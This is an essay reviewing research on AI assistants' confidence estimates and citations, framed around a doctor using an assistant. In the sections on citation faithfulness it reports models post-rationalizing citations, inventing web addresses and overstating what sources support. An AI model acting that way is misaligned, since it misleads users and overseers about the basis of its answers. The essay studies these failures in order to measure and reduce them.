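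The Wikipedia questions show that SuffiCE responds to the content of the evidence, not only its amount. Some of them come with three paragraphs, each supplying a fact needed to understand the next. After two paragraphs, the untrained model's confidence averaged 71%, but it was right only 6% of the time. SuffiCE's confidence averaged 16%.

The training carried over only partly to other cases. When a Qwen model trained on the exam cases was tested on the hospital patients, its AUROC was better than the untrained model's (0.746 versus 0.689), but its Brier score was worse (0.167 versus 0.124). Its stated confidence was too low because answers to the exam cases were wrong more often. A hospital would need results from its own patients to correct the confidence figures.

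The confidence estimate can come from a different model than the one that answers. The largest Qwen model, trained on Kimi's success rates, predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi did after the same training. A hospital could therefore use one model to estimate when another is likely to be right.

#### Sufficient for whom?

Li and colleagues call evidence sufficient to the extent that the model answers correctly from it, so the same documents can be sufficient for one model and not for another. Someone who grades evidence would object that this definition treats evidence only as a means to accuracy.

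In one of the Wikipedia questions, the model had to work out when the party that Alaska usually supports took control of the Senate. Even with all three paragraphs, including the one with the date, it was right only 20% of the time. SuffiCE gave a confidence of 19%, close to the model's actual accuracy. But the paragraphs contain enough evidence to settle the question, and a careful reader could be nearly certain of the answer. The model can also be right for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If it remembers a published case from its training, it may name the disease from the patient's history alone. SuffiCE would then learn to treat the history as sufficient, even though the doctor could not justify the diagnosis to the patient on that basis.

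The experiments also varied how complete the evidence was, but not how reliable it was. They included no badly run trials or faulty biopsies. If they had, SuffiCE would have learned to lower its confidence only where such flaws made the model's answers wrong more often.

SuffiCE's definition is reasonable for the decision it is meant to support. An assistant choosing between answering and looking further has to estimate whether its answer would be right, and a perfect set of documents is of little use if it can't interpret them. But a single confidence score doesn't show whether evidence is missing or the model can't interpret what it has. If a test is missing, the doctor should order it. But "seek more information" is bad advice when the results are complete and the model can't interpret them, and the doctor should ask a specialist instead.

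### Unhelpful and contradictory documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the search often returns unhelpful documents. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how such documents affect models of about 7 billion parameters answering factual questions. They measured confidence by how much a model's repeated answers agreed. On the English questions, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant documents, and 0.026 with one supporting document and nine irrelevant ones.

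When a supporting document is present, a model that finds the answer in it will be both confident and right, which lowers the Brier score even if the model is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the models as extremely well calibrated in this condition. The scores for verbalized confidence were also erratic. With one prompt, the score was 0.208 when the supporting document came with nine irrelevant ones but 0.042 when it came with nineteen.

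When all the documents were irrelevant, the models were overconfident in the answers they gave, but they also refused to answer some questions they could have answered correctly without any documents.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied verbalized confidence in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the models used real Wikipedia searches, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58. To find out why, the researchers gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer and then added two more passages of one kind:

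- Irrelevant passages, and passages on the same topic that did not answer the question, raised the models' confidence, although they contained no useful information.
- Passages supporting a wrong answer left confidence about the same, but calibration became much worse.

The second result resembles Nazzal's, since conflicting evidence made answers less reliable without making the model less confident.

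Liu and colleagues propose three rules. A model should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage is helpful, it should answer from what it learned in training, with the confidence it would have had without the passages. It should do the same if the passages contradict each other, because it can't reliably tell which one is right. They trained each model on about 2,000 of its own responses in which it had judged the passages correctly, applied the rules, and stated high confidence in right answers or low confidence in wrong ones. Average ECE across the four models fell from about 0.41 to 0.30, and average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the written judgments helped much less, so assessing the passages first seems useful.

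The rule about contradictions makes sense for two equally plausible anonymous passages, but less sense in medicine, where a large randomized trial may contradict a forum post. When studies disagree, GRADE reviewers first look for an explanation. If they can't find one, they lower their rating, but they don't discard all the studies. Under the rule, a single false page could make an assistant disregard a whole set of good trials.

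### Weak studies

Many of the documents a doctor's assistant finds will be small or badly run studies, rather than irrelevant or false ones. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models allow for such weaknesses. It gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each conclusion, the models had to answer whether the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

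The best models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, matched the reviewers on only about 60% to 62% of the questions. The models agreed with the reviewers more often when the GRADE certainty of the evidence was higher, and also when more of the individual studies pointed to the reviewers' answer. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models were overconfident and showed "a lack of scientific skepticism toward low-quality findings".

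Lower agreement on weak evidence does not prove this, though it is plausible, because a model that accepts a weak study's findings uncritically will report a benefit where a reviewer would call the effect uncertain. Reviewers disagree with one another about how much a flaw matters, so even a sceptical reader would match them less often on these questions. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies. For the others they had only the abstract, which often leaves out the flaws that lower a grade.

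These models were less accurate when the evidence was weaker, so calibrated confidence would also have had to fall with the GRADE level. That might not be true of a better model. If a model matched the reviewers every time, it would be right to state 100% confidence in every answer, including the answer that a treatment's effect is uncertain. The doctor would have to learn the strength of the evidence from the answer itself, because the percentage would be the same for every question.

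## Whether the cited source is the one the model used

A doctor who can't tell from a percentage how strong the evidence is can look at the citations instead. If the assistant links to a large, well-run trial, she can base her own confidence on that. But this works only if the source exists, supports the claim, and played a part in producing the answer. She can check the first by clicking the link and the second by reading the source carefully, but reading it won't show her whether the model used it.

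### Sources that do not exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% of all the addresses were both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those missing from the archive had probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that it never saved.

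Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with a simpler search. Most of this difference comes from one Google agent, which invented 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. In a separate test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead on medical questions and 4.0% on mathematics.

Developers can largely fix the problem of dead links by giving models a tool for testing them. In three models, this cut the share of confirmed dead links from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. A weaker model used the same tool but kept proposing links flagged as dead.

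### Sources that do not support the claim

Several audits in 2026 checked whether the cited pages support what AI systems write. Three of them examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches, the AI company Oumi used hard factual questions with known answers, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had models search the web and write research reports.

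| Audit | Material | Claims that the cited sources support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | 89% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, hard factual questions | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by eleven commercial models | 39% to 77% |

The results for AI Overviews differ partly because the audits used different rules. Xu and colleagues read whole pages and accepted a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it. Oumi read only the passages that Google's links pointed to. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for it. The program they used found support for 47% of statements. Because it was stricter than human readers, they corrected the figure to 57%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%.

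The 89% figure is weak evidence about medicine because about half of the trending searches concerned sports, and only 74 of the 7,583 Overviews concerned health. In one health question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims they were cited for. A doctor could therefore correctly rate a cited study as excellent and still be misled about what it found.

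A correct answer can also have poor citations. Oumi found that 91% of Overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were right and had support for every claim. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even though accuracy improved. The support figures are harsh in one respect, because one unsupported detail counts against the whole Overview even if the answer itself has a source.

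For the health questions, Agnoli and colleagues compared support with scores based on doctors' criteria for a good answer and found a correlation of 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest (40.4% and 39.2%). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for omissions, which checking citations can't detect, and errors by the automated judges would also hide a real link. Still, these results give the doctor no reason to treat a well-cited Overview as more accurate.

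In the research reports, nearly all the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, so a quick check would have found little wrong. But when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their method may exaggerate the failures, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the citation may have been intended for only some of them.

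Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where such errors arise. In the systems they studied, some agents search and summarize pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the final report. Agents that summarized one document at a time had error rates of 0.9% and 14.9% in two systems. In a third, Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries of several documents at once had an error rate of 62%.

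Even so, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of those were claims that its material didn't support. In the rest, the material contained the claim, but the citation was missing, incomplete or impossible to trace. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it source excerpts instead of notes raised the share of properly cited claims by about five percentage points.

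Newer models still overstate what their sources contain. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, papers related to research questions. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper came close to answering the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors and kept 9 of the 12 correct claims.

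### Sources that played no part in the answer

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call it faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

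Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name the capital of Germany. Its search returns one document that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may have memorized the answer in training, and may choose "Berlin" before looking for a document that agrees with it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the model then cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as in the faithful case. If it only looks for the word "Berlin", it may cite the document about nightlife, which doesn't support the answer.

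When a system writes the whole answer before looking for sources, its citations are unfaithful by design. Wallat and colleagues instead tested a system that retrieves documents first, reasoning that an irrelevant document should not attract a faithful citation. They had Command R+, which Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation, answer real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 57% of cases when it had previously judged that passage relevant but not cited it. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random passages.

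The conclusion that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized is too strong. The 57% comes from passages altered to attract a citation, so it is not the rate in ordinary use. A model might also take its answer from the right passage but attach the wrong citation label.

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a model used the source it cites. A model that has memorized Germany's capital would write "Berlin" with or without the cited document, but the document may still have contributed to the answer. Van Dort and Heuss therefore study how a model produces its citations internally.

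### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller Qwen model:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers take four consecutive words from a sentence and add them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
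3. The model answers again, and a program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available.

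The earlier test did not measure how often a model would have cited the same passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan subtract that rate:

effect = Pr(cites the passage | words planted) − Pr(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero because, without the planted words, the model receives the same text as before and gives the same answer, which did not cite that passage for the sentence.

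The control matters more in another version, where they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because they had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, so the high rate doesn't show that the words caused the citations.

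These are the results of the main version, for the original Qwen model and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

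The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text, which may explain its lower rates. RAGTruth's answers are also longer.

Rewarding the agents for correct final answers did not make their citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference from the original model was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. But there is little reason to expect one, because an agent that answers correctly and cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer. Training on correct answers alone also did little to improve the calibration of stated confidence. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planted-words test in training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

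Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches to give every model the same passages, so the agents may cite differently in normal use. They also acknowledge another explanation for the results, which is that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words are in that passage. This explanation is unconvincing for the cartoon, since "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify a role or a film, but they did not check how often it might apply.

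The test also can't detect a model that answers from memory and then picks the passage that best supports its answer. Planted words would not mislead such a model, although all its citations would be unfaithful. The true rate of post-rationalization could therefore be higher than the rate in the table. It could also be lower if some models used the right passage and only mislabelled it.

### Right answers from wrong facts

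A model can also reach a correct answer from false evidence. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, call this spurious correctness. Asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first, a model may answer "Kurosawa" and give 1980 and 1994 as the years of their first awards. The answer is right, but the correct year for Kurosawa is 1951. They had earlier found spurious correctness in 31% of cases in JEMHopQA, a set of Japanese questions that require combining two or three facts.

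Confidence in the final answer can hide such errors. Ishii and colleagues therefore have the model list each fact it relies on in a fixed form, such as "Kurosawa, first Academy Award, 1980", before it answers. They ask each question ten times, and a fact's confidence is the share of the ten responses that include it. The lowest confidence is the score for the evidence as a whole, because one false fact can make the evidence unreliable. If Tarantino's year appears in nine responses and Kurosawa's in three, the score is 0.3, however confident the model is in its answer.

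This score distinguished spuriously correct answers from properly supported ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.84 across three models, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence in the answer. Asking for the facts as well as the answer also improved the calibration of answer confidence in two of the models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.24 in one of them, a Llama model, but rose from 0.14 to 0.16 in the third model.

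The method is weakest when a false fact is close to the truth. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false facts in which the models had full confidence. About half were numbers near the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and more than a third involved names that were similar or belonged to the same category. In medicine, the method might miss a slightly wrong dose in the same way.

The models in this experiment produced the facts from memory, not from documents. Confidence in each fact is still a prediction of accuracy, since it estimates whether "1980" is right, not how good the evidence for it is. But if an assistant gave a separate confidence figure for each claim in its answer, the doctor would know which citation to check first.

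### Does an unused source still give a good reason?

One could object that faithfulness doesn't matter to a reader who checks the source. If the doctor opens the cited trial and finds it large, well run and relevant to her patient, she has good reason to believe the drug works, whether or not the assistant used the trial. People often remember a fact and look up a reference for it later, which doesn't make the reference any worse. In Feldman and Conee's terms, the doctor's belief could be well-founded even though the assistant's answer would not be.

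The objection is right about claims that one reliable source can settle, such as the capital of Germany or the maximum dose on a drug's label. A source the model didn't use can even add evidence. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, the model's memory is right about such drugs 80% of the time, and a document is independently right 90% of the time. If both indicate that the drug works, the chance that it does is 97%. If the model had copied its answer from the document, the chance would be only 90%.

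This gain disappears if the system ignores other documents and searches until it finds one that supports its answer. It would then find support whether or not the drug worked, so the chance would stay at 80%. The gain also shrinks if the model learned the answer from the same document in training. Agnoli and colleagues point out that Gemini may have learned from the pages that the Overviews cite.

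The objection is much weaker when the answer depends on a whole body of evidence. Suppose researchers run 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. A system that starts with the answer "it works" and then looks for support could cite that trial, and the doctor might read it carefully without finding a flaw. A faithful citation would not guarantee a balanced answer either, because the search might return only the favourable trial. But a system that forms its answer from the documents it retrieves might answer differently if it found the other 19.

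Faithfulness also matters when the assistant offers the quality of its sources as a reason to trust its answer. If it reports moderate certainty because it cites two decent trials, but the answer came from memory, that rating may describe the trials correctly without indicating how reliable the memory is. Calibration doesn't require faithfulness because it depends only on outcomes.

Finally, when evidence changes, a hospital needs to know which of its assistant's answers depend on it. If a journal retracts a trial, the hospital may want to find every answer that relied on it, and searching for answers that cite the trial will work only if the citations are faithful. If the hospital replaces an outdated guideline, the assistant may keep giving the old advice from memory. To check for this, Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the relevant information in a cited document. The model should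 then either change its statement or stop citing the document for it. The hospital could alter the guideline in a test copy of the system and ask the same questions again.

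## What users do with confidence and citations, and what they need

What the doctor needs from the assistant depends on what she can do next. Suppose she gains 10 points if she prescribes the drug and it works, and loses 20 if it doesn't work, because of its side effects. Not prescribing it is worth nothing either way. If p is the chance that the drug works, prescribing it is worth on average

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

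This is positive when p is above two thirds. At 70%, prescribing is worth 1 point, so she should prescribe if she has to decide now.

But she may be able to order a test first, which subtracts 0.5 points. If there is little evidence behind the 70%, the result might move the probability to 95% or 20%. These have to average out to 70%, so the chance of getting 95% is two thirds. She would prescribe at 95%, which is worth 8.5 points, but not at 20%. Testing first is therefore worth about 5.2 points (two thirds of 8.5, minus 0.5 for the test). If there is already plenty of evidence, the same test might move the probability only to 72% or 68%. She would prescribe in either case, so testing would only lose her 0.5 points.

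An assistant that reports only "70%" gives the doctor the same information in both situations, although she should order the test in one and skip it in the other. Even with thin evidence, she would prescribe without testing if the probability were 95% and the worst result would lower it only to 75%. And if a failed treatment lost her 5 points instead of 20, testing first would be worth only slightly more than prescribing at once (about 5.7 points versus 5.5), even with thin evidence. The assistant usually lacks information about what its user stands to lose, so it can't decide for her whether the evidence is good enough.

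Users also have tasks that involve other people or the assistant itself:

| What the user has to do | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Act now | A calibrated probability for cases like this one |
| Decide whether to look further | The probability, and how far new evidence could move it |
| Justify the choice to a patient or colleague | A description of the evidence and its flaws |
| Contest the answer | The specific claims and passages behind it |

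A probability alone is enough only for the first task. It is least useful for the last, because "70%" gives the doctor nothing specific to dispute. An answer that includes its facts is easier to challenge. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one answer wrongly stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve questions had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

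*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally, and warns that they may not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how far people fell short of optimal use in a task where the clues included whether a face flickered. People's decisions captured about 15% of the available information value without the AI's predictions and about 30% with them. The predictions alone contained about 65%, so people would have done better to rely on the AI.

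### What readers think the number means

A calibrated 70% helps the doctor only if she reads it as the chance that the answer is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and found that people also read percentages in other ways. Some thought a percentage was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

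The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. The most common were searching online and reading the chatbot's sources.

They also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, a combination of these or nothing. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The difference is small, given that the percentages shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Ratings differed just as little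 between right answers (3.78) and wrong ones (3.63), even though the wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose.

This experiment shows how much people respond to a confidence display, but not whether an accurate one would help them, because the researchers showed both high and low confidence with right answers and with wrong ones. The displays also stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right, but this doesn't mean the displays failed, because people don't need a forecast once they know the outcome.

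### The gap between models and readers

When an assistant shows no confidence figure, readers have to judge from its wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. In its experiments, 301 people read explanations from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' normal explanations, readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

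Steyvers and colleagues added "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to the explanations, and readers thought answers were more likely to be right when the wording was more confident. To simulate an assistant that hedges accurately, the researchers then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

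But the readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could use only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, and most knew little about the subject. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps someone who has a better way to find the answer, such as a doctor who can order a test or ask a specialist. An experiment that doesn't give participants such an option will understate the value of a confidence figure.

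*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result but explains it differently. Confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Evidence could help, because a doctor who reads the studies may recognize some of the wrong answers.

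Readers also assign different probabilities to the same hedging words. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent a hedged statement as a distribution of the probabilities readers might perceive, using language models in place of human readers. Their method adjusts the distribution's average to match past results but keeps its concentration, for which they say no natural target exists. The width of the distribution reflects how much readers disagree about the words, not how much evidence there is. A vague phrase would have a wide distribution even if the evidence came from thousands of patients, so an assistant has to describe thin evidence to convey it.

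### How citations affect trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random links from other people's questions instead of relevant ones. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

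Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence for the effect of random citations is weak. After adjusting for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Participants checked only 9.8% of answers with citations, even though checking only meant hovering over a number to see the web address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. People who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, as Ding and colleagues had predicted, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. Participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

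A larger experiment gives better evidence that worthless citations can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that shows how confident the model is in each part of the text. It lowered trust, and they conclude that this happens whether the model's confidence is high or low. But participants saw either low-confidence highlighting only or a mixture of both kinds, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an answer highlighted entirely as high-confidence. The doctor may also need to trust the answer less if some of it is doubtful.

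How citations affect readers' preferences depends on the setting. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on answers from AI search systems, users preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers about scientific literature, found that users clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. People who ask about research may be more used to reading references. A developer who trains an assistant on votes from general users could teach it to add irrelevant links.

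### Whether sources improve decisions

More trust is useful only if people become better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The experiment that included the question about Brazil tested this directly. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with it:

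| What came with the answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good display should, but people still agreed with about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

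One reason is that 189 of the 308 never clicked on a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on a question, 2.11 minutes instead of 1.08. Some of the benefit may be because more careful people chose to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, so the results may overstate how much sources help with ordinary assistants, whose citations often don't support their claims.

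The best display depends on how accurate the assistant is. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, the explanation would help overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Many assistants are more accurate than that, so a hospital that wants the fewest errors overall might keep the explanations. A hospital mainly concerned with catching the assistant's mistakes should prefer sources alone.

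Showing the relevant passage can reduce the time users spend checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers using the full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People checked as accurately with the passages as with the full document, and faster. They were also quick with the explanations, but relied on them too much and made more mistakes. To check whether a trial supports the assistant's claim, the doctor should therefore read the relevant paragraph of the trial rather than rely on another model's explanation.

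### Using two reports at once

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people each saw eight claims. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the certainty figure in 31.0%. They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The certainty figure can't explain this gap, because it was high equally often for right and wrong verdicts. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from reading them rather than from people's own judgment of the claims.

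The certainty figure had a separate effect, as people accepted 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. They can evidently respond to both the evidence and the figure, but this doesn't show that they combine them well. The study was also a poor test of how people respond to a probability, because the percentage came from a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities were. For one claim, the system gave the verdict "false" with 31% certainty. If that were the chance that the verdict was right, "true" would have been the better answer. Participants therefore had good reason to prefer the evidence.

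In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far higher rate than in the experiments with links. Checking was easy because the documents opened on the same page, and participants had a reason to check because their task was to judge the AI's output. Few assistants make checking this easy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), an audit of 1,517 references in nine chat systems, concludes that current designs often reduce references to static decoration.

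People who can see the evidence don't always judge its quality well. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility. By that standard, "7 of 10 patients improved" might look like strong evidence, even if the study had only ten patients and no comparison group.

The chatbot experiment with 5,151 people also included a version that combined sources with a sentence of "confidence language". People rated it highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for a confidence label in a speech bubble. The sentence actually described the evidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. The result gives some support to describing the evidence in words, but this comparison didn't test a probability and an evidence rating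 together.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey experiments are more encouraging. National security professionals responded separately to a probability and to the quality of the evidence, though they had professional experience of such judgments.

### An answer in two parts

An assistant could answer the doctor's question like this:

> **Chance that the drug will help this patient: 70%.**
>
> **Evidence: very low certainty.** The only study had ten patients and no comparison group. A genetic test would probably raise the chance to about 95% or lower it to about 20%.

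If good randomized trials supported the answer, the first part might stay the same, while the second would be labeled "high certainty" and would show that the test would move the chance only to 72% or 68%. The doctor could then see that the test is worth ordering in one case but not the other.

The first part defines the percentage, so she is less likely to read it as the share of the answer that came from a source. The second gives the flaw along with the grade, so she can explain her decision or dispute the rating. The relevant passage from the study should appear directly below, so she doesn't have to open another page. A long explanation would add little and might make her overconfident.

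Excellent trials can show precisely that a drug helps 70% of patients, but some readers may think that "high certainty" and "70%" contradict each other. Others may count weak evidence twice by lowering a 70% estimate that already accounts for it.

The second part is harder to produce than the first, because researchers have not yet shown that language models can grade evidence reliably. Predicting the effect of a test also requires further probabilities, each of which can be wrong. The doctor can at least check whether the probabilities given for each possible result could average 70%.

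Two parts also take longer to read. If checking the evidence adds a minute to each question, as clicking on sources did, a doctor who asks 30 questions a day will spend an extra half hour. That is too long to spend on questions where nothing she is likely to find would change what she does. An assistant could leave out the second part for recipes and show it by default for medical treatment, where more users say they want to know about uncertainty.

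A developer could evaluate the format by telling two groups of doctors that a drug has a 70% chance of helping, with one group told that the evidence is thin and the other that it is strong. If the format works, the first group will order the test more often, but both groups will give the same estimate of the chance that the drug will help.

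## What overseers need

A hospital can count how often an assistant has been right, but how much it can conclude from that count depends on how many outcomes are known.

Suppose the hospital collects answers that the assistant gave at 80% confidence, and wants a 95% interval that reaches no more than five percentage points either side of the success rate. The number of answers it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

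With p = 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 246 answers. Halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples that to 984. Each confidence level needs its own set of answers, so testing the five levels from 50% to 90% with a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,460 in total. Checking calibration separately for well-evidenced and poorly evidenced answers doubles that.

Showing that serious errors are very rare takes more cases still. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 0.1% of its answers, the chance that n answers in a row contain none is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 answers. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a dangerous mistake before it can conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one, it needs about 4,700 cases in total. Even an assistant with a rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have a 78% chance of making at least one dangerous mistake in 3,000 cases.

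### Outcomes that come late or never

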